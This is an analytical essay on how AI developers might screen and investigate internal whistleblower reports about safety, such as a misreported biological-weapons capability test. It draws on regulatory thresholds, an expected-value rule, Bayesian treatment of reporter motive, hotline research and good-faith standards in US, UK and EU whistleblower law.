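An allegation of research misconduct warrants an inquiry if it is believable and precise enough to show which records matter, even if the official who receives it does not think it is probably true. Before deciding, the official looks only at readily accessible information. They may talk informally with the complainant, but they do not interview the accused, because the institution wants to secure the evidence before a suspect can alter it. The inquiry should normally take no more than 90 days, and nobody may make a finding of misconduct during it. A full investigation requires preliminary facts indicating that the allegation "may have substance".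 An institution that decides against an inquiry must record its reasons in enough detail for the Office of Research Integrity to review them, and keep the record for seven years.

An AI developer could copy much of this. The engineer's report is specific and believable, so the assessor should save the logs before telling the testers that anyone has complained. Saving them takes almost no effort and also protects them from routine deletion. But the rule suits allegations better than warnings. Its definition of misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion, so an employee's warning about a danger that nobody has lied about would not meet it.

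The US Office of Special Counsel (OSC) sets a higher bar. It requires a significant probability that the information reveals wrongdoing, based on something like first-hand observation or documents, and will not rely on speculation or unsupported second-hand information. Under the United States Code's *Provisions relating to disclosures of violations of law, gross mismanagement* (2023), the Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether a disclosure meets this standard. If it does, the agency head has 60 days to report, unless the Special Counsel agrees to a longer period. OSC then sends the agency's report to the president and the responsible committees of Congress.

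A high bar makes sense for OSC because it has no authority to investigate disclosures itself. It has to judge what the employee supplies, interview them by telephone, and then decide whether to make someone else conduct a formal investigation. A company's assessor can open the logs. If they required a significant probability before looking, they could miss the evidence that would establish it.

Under the federal law, when a federal employee's disclosure about their own agency falls short of the "substantial likelihood" standard, the Special Counsel may still send it to the agency head if the employee consents. The agency head must then state in writing what action the agency is taking and when it will finish. If the Special Counsel doesn't send the disclosure, it tells the employee why and lists other offices to try. A company could likewise pass a weakly supported report to the relevant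 team and set a date for a written answer.

The NRC accepts any concern that fits its definition, even if no rule was broken. Staff who receive one should pass it on within five days. A board of at least three people, chaired by a senior manager, normally meets within 30 days to judge how much the concern matters for safety and to assign the work. Managers can act before the board meets if the concern raises what the NRC calls an overriding safety issue. If the board sends suspected wrongdoing to the agency's investigators, it gives the case high, normal or low priority. The board meets again if new information changes the concern's safety significance. Staff should also evaluate a concern before any licensing decision it affects, and the equivalent deadline for an AI developer is the launch.

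Accepting every report reduces the work of screening at intake but leaves more reports to manage afterward, and the NRC has dedicated coordinators for that. A developer with two compliance officers would have to sort reports faster, though it would presumably also receive fewer.

ISO suggests sorting reports by the likelihood and severity of their impact. Its definition of wrongdoing includes actions that risk harm to public health and safety, even if no harm has happened yet, so it suits warnings about AI better than the research rule does. However, ISO also suggests that assessors may consider financial and reputational damage to the organisation itself. If an AI company mixed these with harm to the public, it could rank a report about an embarrassing email above one about a faulty weapons test.

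These thresholds are higher for more burdensome actions. A developer could follow the same pattern by accepting every report, as the NRC does, and saving the relevant records as soon as a report is specific enough to identify them. It should require stronger evidence before accusing anyone or taking a product off the market.

Some developers may apply a different threshold in practice. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing function needed management's approval to start an investigation, so a report had to meet whatever standard management set. xAI also selected none of the listed ways to get technical expertise for investigations. OpenAI said its function could start investigations independently and consult internal AI experts, withholding case details from them where necessary.

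### A rule for the next step

The connection between evidence and cost can be written as a rule. The assessor should take the next investigative step when

p × r × L > C

- p is the chance that the report is right.
- L is the loss if it is right.
- r is the share of that loss that action could avert.
- C is the cost of the step.

The left side is the loss the company can expect to avert by taking the step. First-hand knowledge and checkable evidence raise p. L is higher when the harm is severe or can't be undone. Control and urgency affect r, because the company can't avert a loss that is beyond its control or has already happened. Specificity makes the step take less work and also raises r, since an investigator who knows where to look is more likely to find the fault. If the company already knows about a problem and is fixing it, r is low because another inquiry would avert little.

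In the evaluation example, the cheapest useful step is to compare the logs with the safety report, which might cost $1,000 in staff time. If the comparison confirms the mismatch, the next step is to rerun the test with the strong prompting that the safety report describes, which would cost $40,000.

For this step, p must be the chance that the weak test hid a dangerous ability, because that is what a rerun can reveal. Let L be an average loss of $1 billion, which could represent a 1 per cent chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. Let r be 0.3, because the model is already public, the rerun might also miss the ability, and managers might respond slowly. These figures are invented.

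Multiplying r by L gives $300 million. Dividing the $40,000 cost by this gives a break-even p of about 0.013 per cent, or 1 in 7,500. The assessor can therefore have good reason to order the rerun even if they think the model is almost certainly harmless. Using the break-even figure is also easier than estimating p directly, because the assessor only has to ask whether anyone could defend a p below 1 in 7,500. That would be difficult without a strong test on record.

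The conclusion would hold even if L were $10 million instead of $1 billion, because the break-even p would be 1.3 per cent, which is still low for a weapons test that the company ran badly. The cost of the step matters more. Withdrawing the model for a month might cost $50 million in lost sales, which would raise the break-even p to about 17 per cent with the original L and r. So the same report can justify an immediate rerun without justifying a withdrawal.

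The simple formula leaves out the cost of acting on the result. Suppose the company would withdraw the model for that month after a bad result, and that 1 rerun in 100 wrongly flags a harmless model. The expected cost of false alarms is then about $500,000 per rerun, over 12 times the price of the rerun itself. The withdrawal also reduces the saving from a true alarm to $250 million. With both corrections, the break-even p rises to about 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 460. The company can bring the break-even p back below 0.02 per cent by repeating the test after a bad result and withdrawing the model only if the second result is also bad, provided false alarms in the two tests are independent and a real danger would show up in both.

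C should also include harm to people, because an investigation can damage the reputations of testers who did nothing wrong. The Office of Research Integrity gives this as one reason for screening allegations before an inquiry.

The formula gives a false sense of precision if people choose the inputs to suit themselves. Somebody who wants to protect the launch can pick a tiny p, or argue that r is zero because the model is already out. The assessor should write down all four figures, with a reason for each, before deciding on the step. A board member who disagrees can then see which figure to question. Whatever result the rule gives, the company must still hold any inquiry that the law or its own policy requires.

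### Claims of catastrophe

If reporters can make L as large as they like, any claim of catastrophe seems to justify action. If the hotline message meant human extinction, the loss would be eight billion lives at $10 million each, or $80 quadrillion. With r still at 0.3, a $40,000 step would be worth taking if the chance that the reporter was right exceeded 1 in 600 billion. No one can tell a probability of 1 in 600 billion from one a thousand times smaller. Employees would learn that mentioning extinction gets their reports handled first, and the engineer's modest, well-documented report would have to wait.

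Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. The problem is worse in an AI company because many people who work on AI safety sincerely believe that extinction is possible, so the assessor can't treat a mention of extinction as a sign of a hoax.

Part of the answer is to take cheap steps first. The rule applies to one step at a time, so it can justify replying to the hotline message without justifying a $40,000 rerun, because the assessor does not yet know which test to rerun. For any particular expensive step, r is close to zero until the reporter supplies some detail. Each cheap step also changes p. For example, if the reporter names a test and its logs match the published account, the case for going further becomes weaker.

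This won't stop a reporter from citing a real log and claiming, without support, that the problem it shows could end the world. The assessor therefore has to require support for L as well as p. In the evaluation example, a large loss occurs only if the model has the ability, someone who wants a weapon uses the model, that person also has the materials and laboratory skill, and nobody stops them. Each of these conditions is uncertain, so the average loss is $1 billion even though the possible disaster would cost $100 billion. The reporter doesn't need to supply these estimates, but somebody with the right expertise should, and the assessor should use their figure instead of the reporter's description of the severity.

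If nobody can justify a figure for L, the company can cap it, perhaps at the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 uses in its definition of catastrophic risk. This would badly undervalue a true warning of extinction. The error hardly matters for cheap steps, since a $40,000 rerun passes even at odds of 1 in 7,500. But if an employee with thin evidence asked the company to halt a $100 million training run, the cap would make the request fail even if p were 10 per cent. The board should decide such a case and take responsibility for the decision, rather than leave it to the formula alone.

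Investigators' time is also limited, and more steps will pass the test than a small team can take. The assessor can rank these steps by expected value per investigator-hour. The figures below are again invented, with L capped at $1 billion.

| Next step | p | r | L | Value (p × r × L) | Time | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the engineer's test | 1% | 0.3 | $1 billion | $3 million | 40 hours | $75,000 |
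| Ask the hotline reporter for details | 0.01% | 0.01 | $1 billion | $1,000 | 6 minutes | $10,000 |
| Correct the date in the safety report | 95% | 1 | $1,000 | $950 | 15 minutes | $3,800 |
| Recheck every safety test because of the hotline message | 0.01% | 0.05 | $1 billion | $5,000 | 1,000 hours | $5 |

The second-best step and the worst are both responses to the hotline message. Asking a six-minute question is worthwhile even though the warning is probably wrong, but a thousand hours of rechecking would cost far more than the $5,000 it could be expected to save. Correcting the wrong date ranks high for such a trivial matter because it takes so little time.

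Without the ceiling, the sender of the hotline message could claim an L so large that even the thousand-hour recheck would rank above the engineer's rerun. The assessor also has to keep the figures current, because r can fall quickly. If someone really is copying the weights tonight, there may be nothing left to avert by the time the engineer's 40-hour rerun is finished.

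## Whether the reporter's motive bears on the truth of the report

The assessor in the evaluation example will probably hear about the engineer's missed promotion before opening the logs. They may suspect, perhaps correctly, that the engineer wants revenge. How much that suspicion should lower their confidence in the report depends on how much of it they can check without relying on the engineer.

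### The argument for content first

The argument for judging a report by its content has three premises:

1. Whether a model is dangerous, or a test was faulty, does not depend on why somebody says so.
2. The assessor's task is to find out whether the model is dangerous or the test was faulty.
3. Where the assessor can check the evidence independently, the reporter's motive adds little.

If all three hold, the assessor should check the evidence first and consider motive only for claims that no check can settle.

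The first premise is nearly always true. The testers gave the model either one attempt at each question or several, and the engineer's feelings about a promotion can't change which they did. The exception is a reporter who may have caused the fault they report. The engineer maintains the testing software, so they could have changed the settings before the run or edited the log after it. The assessor would then be investigating motive as well.

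A check is independent only if the reporter could not have influenced its result. The assessor should use a copy of the log that the reporter cannot edit. They could also look at how much computing the test run used, since a test with several attempts per question needs several times as much as a test with one.

The second premise leaves out part of an assessor's job, which includes dividing investigators' time between reports and may eventually include asking whether somebody is abusing the channel. Motive can be relevant to both tasks, and under some laws it affects which reporters are protected. But none of these uses of motive establishes whether the model the company is selling can help someone make a biological weapon.

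The third premise is the most vulnerable, because some evidence is hard to check and some reports contain no evidence except the reporter's word.

### The genetic fallacy and testimony

Rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor source of chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the ring, so the daydream is no reason to doubt it. Similarly, "they only wrote this because they didn't get promoted" may correctly explain why the engineer wrote the report, but it doesn't show whether the logs match the safety report. People make the opposite mistake when they accept a claim because they admire the person who made it.

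Testimony is a partial exception. If the assessor has only the reporter's statement, the reporter's motive for making it affects how much it is worth as evidence. If the reporter would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, it makes sense to ignore the statement.

A reporter's bad motive can cancel the support that their statement gives to a claim, but it isn't normally evidence against the claim. Similarly, learning that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees is no reason to think the room is at some other temperature. An assessor who decides that they can't trust a reporter should go back to what they believed before the report arrived, rather than conclude that the report is false.

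### The engineer's grievance in numbers

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Applied to a report, it is

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that this person would submit the report if its claim were true, divided by the chance that they would submit it if the claim were false. The claim here is only that the testers used weaker prompting than the safety report describes. Suppose the assessor initially gives this claim a 10 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 9. All figures in this example are invented.

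A neutral engineer who saw such a mismatch might report it 30 per cent of the time, since many people keep quiet. If there were no mismatch, they might misread something and report one 2 per cent of the time. An aggrieved engineer is more likely to report a mismatch in both situations.

| | Neutral engineer | Aggrieved engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this report if the claim is true | 0.3 | 0.5 |
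| Chance of this report if the claim is false | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 15 | 5 |
| Probability of the claim after the report | 62.5% | 35.7% |
| Probability after a positive independent check | 97.1% | 91.7% |

For the neutral engineer, multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 15 gives 15 to 9, a probability of 62.5 per cent. For the aggrieved engineer, the odds are 5 to 9, a probability of 35.7 per cent. The grievance therefore makes a large difference before anyone checks the logs. But 35.7 per cent is still more than three times the starting 10 per cent, and under the cost rule for investigating, it easily justifies spending $1,000 to compare the logs with the safety report.

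The last row assumes a check with a likelihood ratio of 20, meaning a positive result is 20 times as likely if the mismatch is real. The ratio isn't higher because the log might be incomplete, or the testers might have stored a stronger run elsewhere. A positive result reduces the gap between the two engineers from 27 percentage points to about 5. A second positive result, from an independent check of the same quality, would put both probabilities above 99 per cent.

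A negative result narrows the gap less if the check is likely to miss real faults. Suppose it detects 80 per cent of real mismatches and wrongly finds one in 4 per cent of sound tests, which again gives a ratio of 20 for a positive result. After a negative result, the neutral engineer's claim still has a probability of 26 per cent, while the aggrieved engineer's falls to 10 per cent, roughly the assessor's starting probability. The third premise therefore depends on how good the check is. If a check is inconclusive, it is usually better to run another, although the assessor may reasonably give up sooner on the aggrieved engineer's claim.

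The figures also allow for the possibility that aggrieved engineers, who may no longer care about pleasing their manager, report true things that their colleagues keep to themselves. If the safety reports misdescribed 100 of 1,000 tests, neutral engineers would report 30 of the mismatches and raise 18 false alarms, while aggrieved engineers would report 50 and raise 90 false alarms. At $1,000 per comparison, checking the 92 extra reports would cost the company $92,000 and reveal 20 more faults, or $4,600 for each. That is cheap if the tests concern biological weapons. A company that threw out every report from an aggrieved engineer would miss all 50 of the mismatches those engineers found.

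A grievance affects a report's credibility only if it changes the ratio between the engineer's likelihood of reporting a real fault and their likelihood of reporting an imaginary one. If it doubled both, the report would be just as credible. Nobody can measure these likelihoods precisely for a particular engineer. The assessor may also have misunderstood the grievance. An engineer who was passed over for promotion may not have cared much about it, or the company may have passed them over because they had complained about tests before. Colleagues who seem neutral may have grievances the assessor hasn't heard about.

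### Claims that are hard to check

Some reports rest on the reporter's word alone, as in the earlier example of the employee who writes that the head of testing told them to stop looking, when nobody else was in the room. The third premise doesn't apply here, and motive matters about as much as it can in any report. The assessor can still look for partial support, such as a note the employee made that day, a colleague they told at the time, or a test that ended abruptly. The head of testing has a motive too, since they would be in trouble if the accusation were true. An assessor who examines only the reporter's motive will tend to believe the accused by default.

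Impressions of the reporter may also reflect prejudice. *Reject or Protect?*, a study of reports of workplace abuse, proposes that people are less likely to act on a woman's report than on a man's when there is little corroboration, and at least as likely when there is a lot. If so, an assessor who thinks they are judging a reporter's motive may partly be expressing a prejudice, and finding more evidence is a good remedy.

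A selection of documents can mislead even if every document is genuine. Suppose 1 test run in 20 uses weak settings by accident. Someone who searches 40 runs for an embarrassing one has an 87 per cent chance of finding one, even if the team is generally careful. The assessor can therefore learn very little about the team's habits from the log they submit, though the log is still decisive if the safety report relies on that run. A reporter with no grudge can make the same selection without noticing, so the assessor should always ask for the runs the reporter left out. A company can get these more easily than a journalist can, because it owns all the records.

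Researchers on a competing model team might submit five reports about a new model in the week before its launch, hoping to delay it and get its computing power for themselves. Their motive is bad, but they may also be the best-qualified critics in the company, since they run the same tests on their own model. The assessor should check whether the five reports are independent, as they should even if everyone involved means well. Suppose there is a 10 per cent prior probability that a fault exists, and each report is 15 times as likely if it does exist as if it doesn't. Two independent reports would raise the probability to 96 per cent. If the second reporter merely repeats the first, it stays at the 62.5 per cent reached after the first report.

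A campaign like this also uses up investigators' time, which is the best objection to ignoring motive at the start. In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour, but baseless claims gave the participants who acted as prosecutors less reason to investigate, so deterrence improved less than it should have. An assessor who has just read four worthless reports from the rival team might similarly skim the fifth. But screening out the rivals would also lose any true report among the five. It would be better to check each one briefly and take the team's record into account when deciding how much more time to spend, because a record of false reports is evidence about reliability, which is more useful than a guess about motive.

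Conversely, a sincere reporter can be badly mistaken. IZA World of Labor lists misjudgement by well-meaning employees among the drawbacks of internal whistleblowing. In the evaluation example, a new employee with no grudge and nothing to gain might see short instructions in a log and report weak prompting, without knowing that the software stores the detailed instructions in a different file. If such a person would submit the report 60 per cent of the time when the claim was true and 30 per cent when it was false, the likelihood ratio would be only 2, and the report would raise the probability of the claim from 10 to 18 per cent. On these figures, the aggrieved engineer who understands the software deserves roughly twice as much belief as the sincere newcomer who doesn't, but an assessor who relied on motive would believe the newcomer more.

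### Reporters who hope for a reward

An employee might report internally to build a record before claiming a reward from a regulator. Researchers have studied this motive more directly than the others that companies worry about, because they can observe what happens when the size of the reward changes.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) analysed more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act. This American law lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Three appeals-court decisions, issued at different times, made such lawsuits more lucrative in some districts but not others, so the researchers could compare how filings changed in the two groups.

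Whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits in the districts where rewards increased. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5 per cent longer, although it should have rejected the additional cases quickly if larger rewards had mainly attracted people with bad ones. The shares of cases that it joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 per cent. Dey and colleagues concluded that larger rewards did not mainly produce meritless lawsuits. They also did not find that whistleblowers became less likely to report inside the company first.

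An earlier version of the research, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), reported that only 30 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement, which raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. But a low settlement rate doesn't show that rewards caused those allegations, and comparing districts before and after the rewards changed is a much better test. Settlement is also an imperfect measure of truth, because companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid legal costs and whistleblowers sometimes can't prove true allegations.

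*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* says that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American reward programmes. In the paper's model, though, rewards work only if courts are accurate enough and the penalties for fraudulent reports are in proportion to the rewards.

A reward doesn't necessarily replace other motives. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that money made people more likely to report and did little to weaken motives connected with social approval. But money can also put people off. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance and offered some of them payment, which could backfire because people disliked being paid to harm others. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower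 Rewards* (2025) also found a discouraging effect, but it was weaker among people who cared more about others. That is some evidence against the idea that rewards drive away public-spirited reporters and leave only the greedy ones.

Motives are mixed in real cases too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that financial incentives played a moderate role in 27 per cent of its cases, although rewards were rarely available. Some people who hope for money may only want to avoid losing it. Dey and colleagues estimated that whistleblowers' income was about $6,500 a year lower in the long term, and that the expected reward was about $140,000.

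This evidence applies only partly to internal reports about AI risk. Filing a lawsuit takes time and usually a lawyer, which may deter people with weak cases, whereas anyone can message a hotline in a few minutes. Dey and colleagues could not observe complaints that stayed inside the company. The lawsuits also concerned money the government had already paid, and investigators can often check such claims against invoices and contracts. None of the studies measured whether a reward makes people exaggerate a danger that has not yet occurred.

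### Evidence from company hotlines

Without figures from the leading AI developers, the nearest evidence comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the study of American companies that AIWI cites, considers whether employees who expect to be fired might file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection. Stubben and Welch could not test this directly because the company that supplied the data withheld the text of the reports and everything that could identify the people in them.

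*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of the 2018 draft, associates a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of a reporting system with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent lower total settlements. These results make it unlikely that most reports are worthless. If most came from troublemakers, it would be odd for companies with more reports to have less legal trouble, although good management may explain both.

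The same researchers found a more direct clue about self-interest by comparing first-hand and second-hand reports. Managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate the second-hand ones, according to *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). This is surprising, since a person who saw something should know more about it than one who heard about it. The researchers' explanation was that people often make petty reports about their own treatment but seldom do so on someone else's behalf.

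Managers decided which reports counted as substantiated, so the difference is weaker evidence than it seems that selfish reports are more often false. In experiments, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (*Not just hearsay and rumor*, 2024) found that managers gave first-hand reports less credence than second-hand ones because they assumed the employee might be acting out of self-interest. According to Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), managers claim to do the opposite. So the difference may partly reflect managers' suspicion of first-hand reporters, whether or not that suspicion was justified. If a company closes reports because the reporter has a grievance, its records will count those reports as unsubstantiated even when they are true.

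Anonymous reports are another comparison, because an assessor who doesn't know who wrote a report can rarely judge the writer's motive. The latest large dataset is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it has an interest in presenting them as effective. It also supplied the data for Stubben and Welch's research.

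At the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports were anonymous. Investigators substantiated a median of 34 per cent of anonymous reports and 50 per cent of named ones. A company that insisted on knowing the reporter's motive before investigating would therefore be unable to proceed with more than half of its reports, and would risk missing the roughly one third of anonymous reports that proved at least partly correct.

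The gap of 16 percentage points does not show that anonymous reporters are dishonest, because investigators can question a named reporter, while only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters at the median organisation logged back in after submitting their report. NAVEX also leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably end that way more often, in which case investigators confirmed less than 34 per cent of all anonymous reports.

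The subject of a report made a larger difference than whether the reporter gave a name. Across all the organisations together, investigators substantiated 69 per cent of allegations about product quality and safety and 64 per cent about health and safety, but only 32 per cent about discrimination and 16 per cent about retaliation. One possible explanation is that a broken machine is easier to verify than a manager's intentions. Another is that people who report discrimination or retaliation usually have a personal stake, and investigators discount what they say. NAVEX's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

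We can also learn little about AI risk from these hotline statistics. More than half of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied concerned personnel matters, such as harassment. None of NAVEX's 24 categories is for dangerous AI models, and the closest one, product quality and safety, accounted for 0.69 per cent of reports in 2025. More importantly, a substantiation rate mostly measures how often investigators agreed that something had happened. An employee can be right that a model poses a serious risk even if nobody ever misuses it, and there is no obvious way to count that in a hotline statistic.

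### When the assessor should consider motive

It is safest to check the report's claims before considering the reporter's motive. Before learning more about the reporter, the assessor should list each factual claim and the record or person that could confirm it. If the company is large enough, a colleague can remove the reporter's name and history before the assessor sees the report. Once the checks are complete, if a claim still depends on somebody's word, the assessor can ask what that person stands to gain or lose. They should ask the same about the testers and whoever approved the launch. If motive changes the assessment of a claim, the assessor should write down which claim and why, so that a reviewer can disagree.

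The engineer's report leaves nothing for this last stage, because anyone with a trustworthy copy of the logs can check all of it.

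## Good faith, reasonable belief and malice as conditions of protection

Even if the logs prove the engineer in the evaluation example right, the company might still want to punish them for reporting. Whether it may depends on the applicable law or policy. Most such laws and policies protect reporters only if they acted in "good faith" or held a "reasonable belief".

"Good faith" has at least three meanings. It can require only that reporters honestly believe what they say, that they also have reasonable grounds for believing it, or that they also bear no malice toward anyone. An engineer who has read the logs correctly and is glad to get the testers into trouble meets the first two requirements but not the third.

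### How OpenAI and Anthropic define good faith

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs further attention. People who know that their report is false or misleading act in bad faith, and OpenAI does not protect them. The definition doesn't mention the reporter's feelings, so a grudge over a promotion should not affect whether the reporter is protected.

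The standard for reasonable belief is fairly low. For misconduct, the reporter only has to believe that it "may have occurred". For a safety concern, the belief is about whether the company has done enough, so an employee could think that a model is probably safe and still reasonably believe that somebody should look again. But a report can be literally true and still be "misleading". The engineer would lose protection, for example, if they submitted the log of the weak run while knowing that the testers had repeated the test properly the next day.

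OpenAI doesn't say what happens to an employee who sincerely reports a concern without reasonable grounds. The employee doesn't meet its definition of good faith, which requires a reasonable belief, or fit its description of bad faith, which requires knowing that the report is false. On a strict reading, OpenAI has promised them no protection. The definition of good faith is also circular, because it relies on the term "AI safety concern", which OpenAI describes as a "good-faith concern" about harm. A generous assessor could take "good-faith" in that phrase to mean simply honest.

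Anthropic's policy, as revised in February 2026, also requires that the reporter not act with malicious intent. An Anthropic employee in the engineer's position could therefore be right about everything and still not be protected by the policy. The condition shouldn't affect someone who reports in the hope of a reward or a better job, since wanting money is different from wanting to hurt a colleague. It does affect people who resent their colleagues, and they can't easily tell in advance how much resentment would disqualify them.

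### SB 53's two standards

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets different standards for using a developer's anonymous channel and for protection against retaliation. An employee whose job covers serious safety risks may use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that their information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute. The ban on retaliation applies if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses either.

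SB 53 doesn't define good faith, but another of its provisions suggests what the term means. That provision forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were also reasonable in the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement would be redundant if good faith already included it. Honest belief is therefore probably enough to use the channel.

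According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), the two standards leave a gap in protection. Suppose an employee sends an honest but poorly grounded warning through the anonymous channel. The investigator's questions reveal who wrote it, and a manager takes the employee off the project. The employee was entitled to use the channel but has no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies to try to identify anonymous reporters, so employees in this gap may lose the anonymity that is their main safeguard under the law.

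LawAI also says a strength of SB 53 is that it clearly prohibits retaliation against people who qualify to use the channel. Given the gap LawAI describes, the law clearly protects only those who also have reasonable cause.

The gap is probably small for someone with documents. LawAI considers "reasonable cause" a standard that favours whistleblowers, and the standard matches California's older whistleblower law. The engineer has a log that contradicts the safety report, so they would have little trouble meeting it on that point. The sincere newcomer who overlooks the file with the detailed instructions is less certain to be protected. Their mistake might well be reasonable if nobody had told them about the file, but a court could easily decide otherwise if the log listed the file and they didn't open it.

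An employee can also have reasonable cause for one belief and not for another. The engineer has strong grounds to think the safety report is inaccurate, but much weaker grounds to think the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths. They would be safer relying on the inaccuracy, if it violates the statute.

A developer could close the gap in one sentence by promising not to retaliate against anyone who honestly uses the channel. OpenAI's policy doesn't do this, because its definition of good faith requires reasonable belief. An employee who knows only this definition might even conclude that they need reasonable grounds to use the anonymous channel at all.

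### Britain's experience with a motive test

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 once had a condition close to Anthropic's. It protected most reports only if the worker made them in good faith, and the courts had to decide whether a worker who reported honestly but out of spite met that condition.

The leading case concerned Mrs Street, an administrative worker at a centre in Derbyshire that advised unemployed people. She wrote to the treasurer of a council that funded the centre, alleging that her manager kept a secret account, had taken foreign trips and made her work for other organisations in the centre's time. An investigation cleared the manager, and the centre fired her. An employment tribunal found that she reasonably believed her allegations were substantially true. It held that she met every condition for protection except good faith, because personal antagonism towards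 the manager had motivated her.

In *Street v. Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2003), Street's lawyer argued before the Employment Appeal Tribunal that good faith meant only an honest intention, so Street's belief in her allegations was enough. The employer replied that Parliament meant to protect disclosures in the public interest, not grudges. The judges agreed with the employer on this point. They found that a person can believe an allegation and still make it out of antagonism, and they held that promoting a grudge was contrary to the Act's purpose. But they sent the case back so that Street could argue that her firing was unfair on ordinary grounds.

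The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on good faith in 2004, but Lord Justice Auld held that tribunals should find a lack of good faith only if an ulterior motive was the "dominant or predominant purpose" of the disclosure (quoted in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust*, 2010). He recognised that employees may understandably resent an employer who refuses to put something right. Lord Justice Wall added that reporters are unlikely to have warm feelings for the people they report.

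The predominant-motive test did not help Miss Meares, though it seems to protect people with mixed motives well. She was a nurse who, after being accused of lateness, wrote her manager an angry letter that included a complaint about bullying. The tribunal doubted that her belief was reasonable, and found that she had written out of antagonism and so had no protection as a whistleblower. Her lawyer argued that the tribunal should have weighed her different motives. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed because the tribunal had identified only one motive, which was necessarily the predominant one. A tribunal that overlooks a reporter's better motives could therefore deny protection without weighing them.

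According to the official notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013), since June 2013 a report no longer has to be made in good faith to qualify for protection, but a tribunal may reduce compensation by up to 25 per cent if it was not. On an award of £80,000, an employee who reported out of spite would keep at least £60,000. Employers can no longer defeat the whole claim with evidence of spite, but they still have a financial reason to look for it.

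The same Act added a condition that the worker must reasonably believe the disclosure to be in the public interest. This condition concerns what workers believe about their report rather than their motive for making it. In the Court of Appeal's decision in *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), Lord Justice Underhill noted that Parliament must have expected some reports to meet the new condition and still be made in bad faith, because otherwise the power to reduce compensation would never apply.

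Mr Nurmohamed had an obvious personal interest. He ran an estate agent's office in Mayfair and told his superiors that the company was manipulating its accounts in a way that lowered commissions for more than 100 senior managers, including him. The employment tribunal found his belief genuine and reasonable without deciding whether he was right, and the Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's decision to protect him. An engineer who reports a badly run biological-weapons test should find it much easier to show a public interest than he did, even if they hope the testers lose their jobs.

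The British test of reasonable belief has a subjective part, that the worker actually holds the belief, and an objective part, that the belief is reasonable. A reasonable belief can still be wrong, even about the law. In an earlier case that the Court of Appeal discussed, an employee reported what he took to be criminal incitement to religious hatred. No such offence existed at the time, but he kept his protection because he reasonably believed that it did.

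### The United States and Europe

Congress made a similar change for federal employees a year before the British reform. Under the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, a disclosure doesn't lose protection because of the employee's motive for making it. The employee's belief must still be reasonable, which means that a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the facts the employee knew or could readily have found out. The Act doesn't cover the staff of private AI developers, but it shows that a law can disregard motive and still require some care.

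The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 covers workers in private companies. Article 6 protects them only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the directive's scope. Under Recital 32, which explains this condition, their motives should not affect whether they are protected. Workers who make an honest and reasonable mistake keep their protection, but those who knowingly report false information get none, and member states must provide penalties for them.

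OpenAI's European appendix nevertheless promises to protect "good-faith reports" of breaches of EU law. This does little harm if good faith means reasonable belief, as OpenAI defines it elsewhere, since that is close to the directive's own test. The phrase would be more of a problem in a policy with a malice condition, because an employee with a grudge could wrongly conclude that they had lost the directive's protection, which a company's policy can't take away.

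The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, has kept motive in its test for protecting whistleblowers. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), it set out criteria for deciding when the Convention's right to freedom of expression protects a whistleblower who goes public. These include good faith, the channel the whistleblower used, the authenticity of the information and the public interest in it. The court said that a disclosure motivated by a personal grievance or the hope of gain would not justify a particularly strong level of protection.

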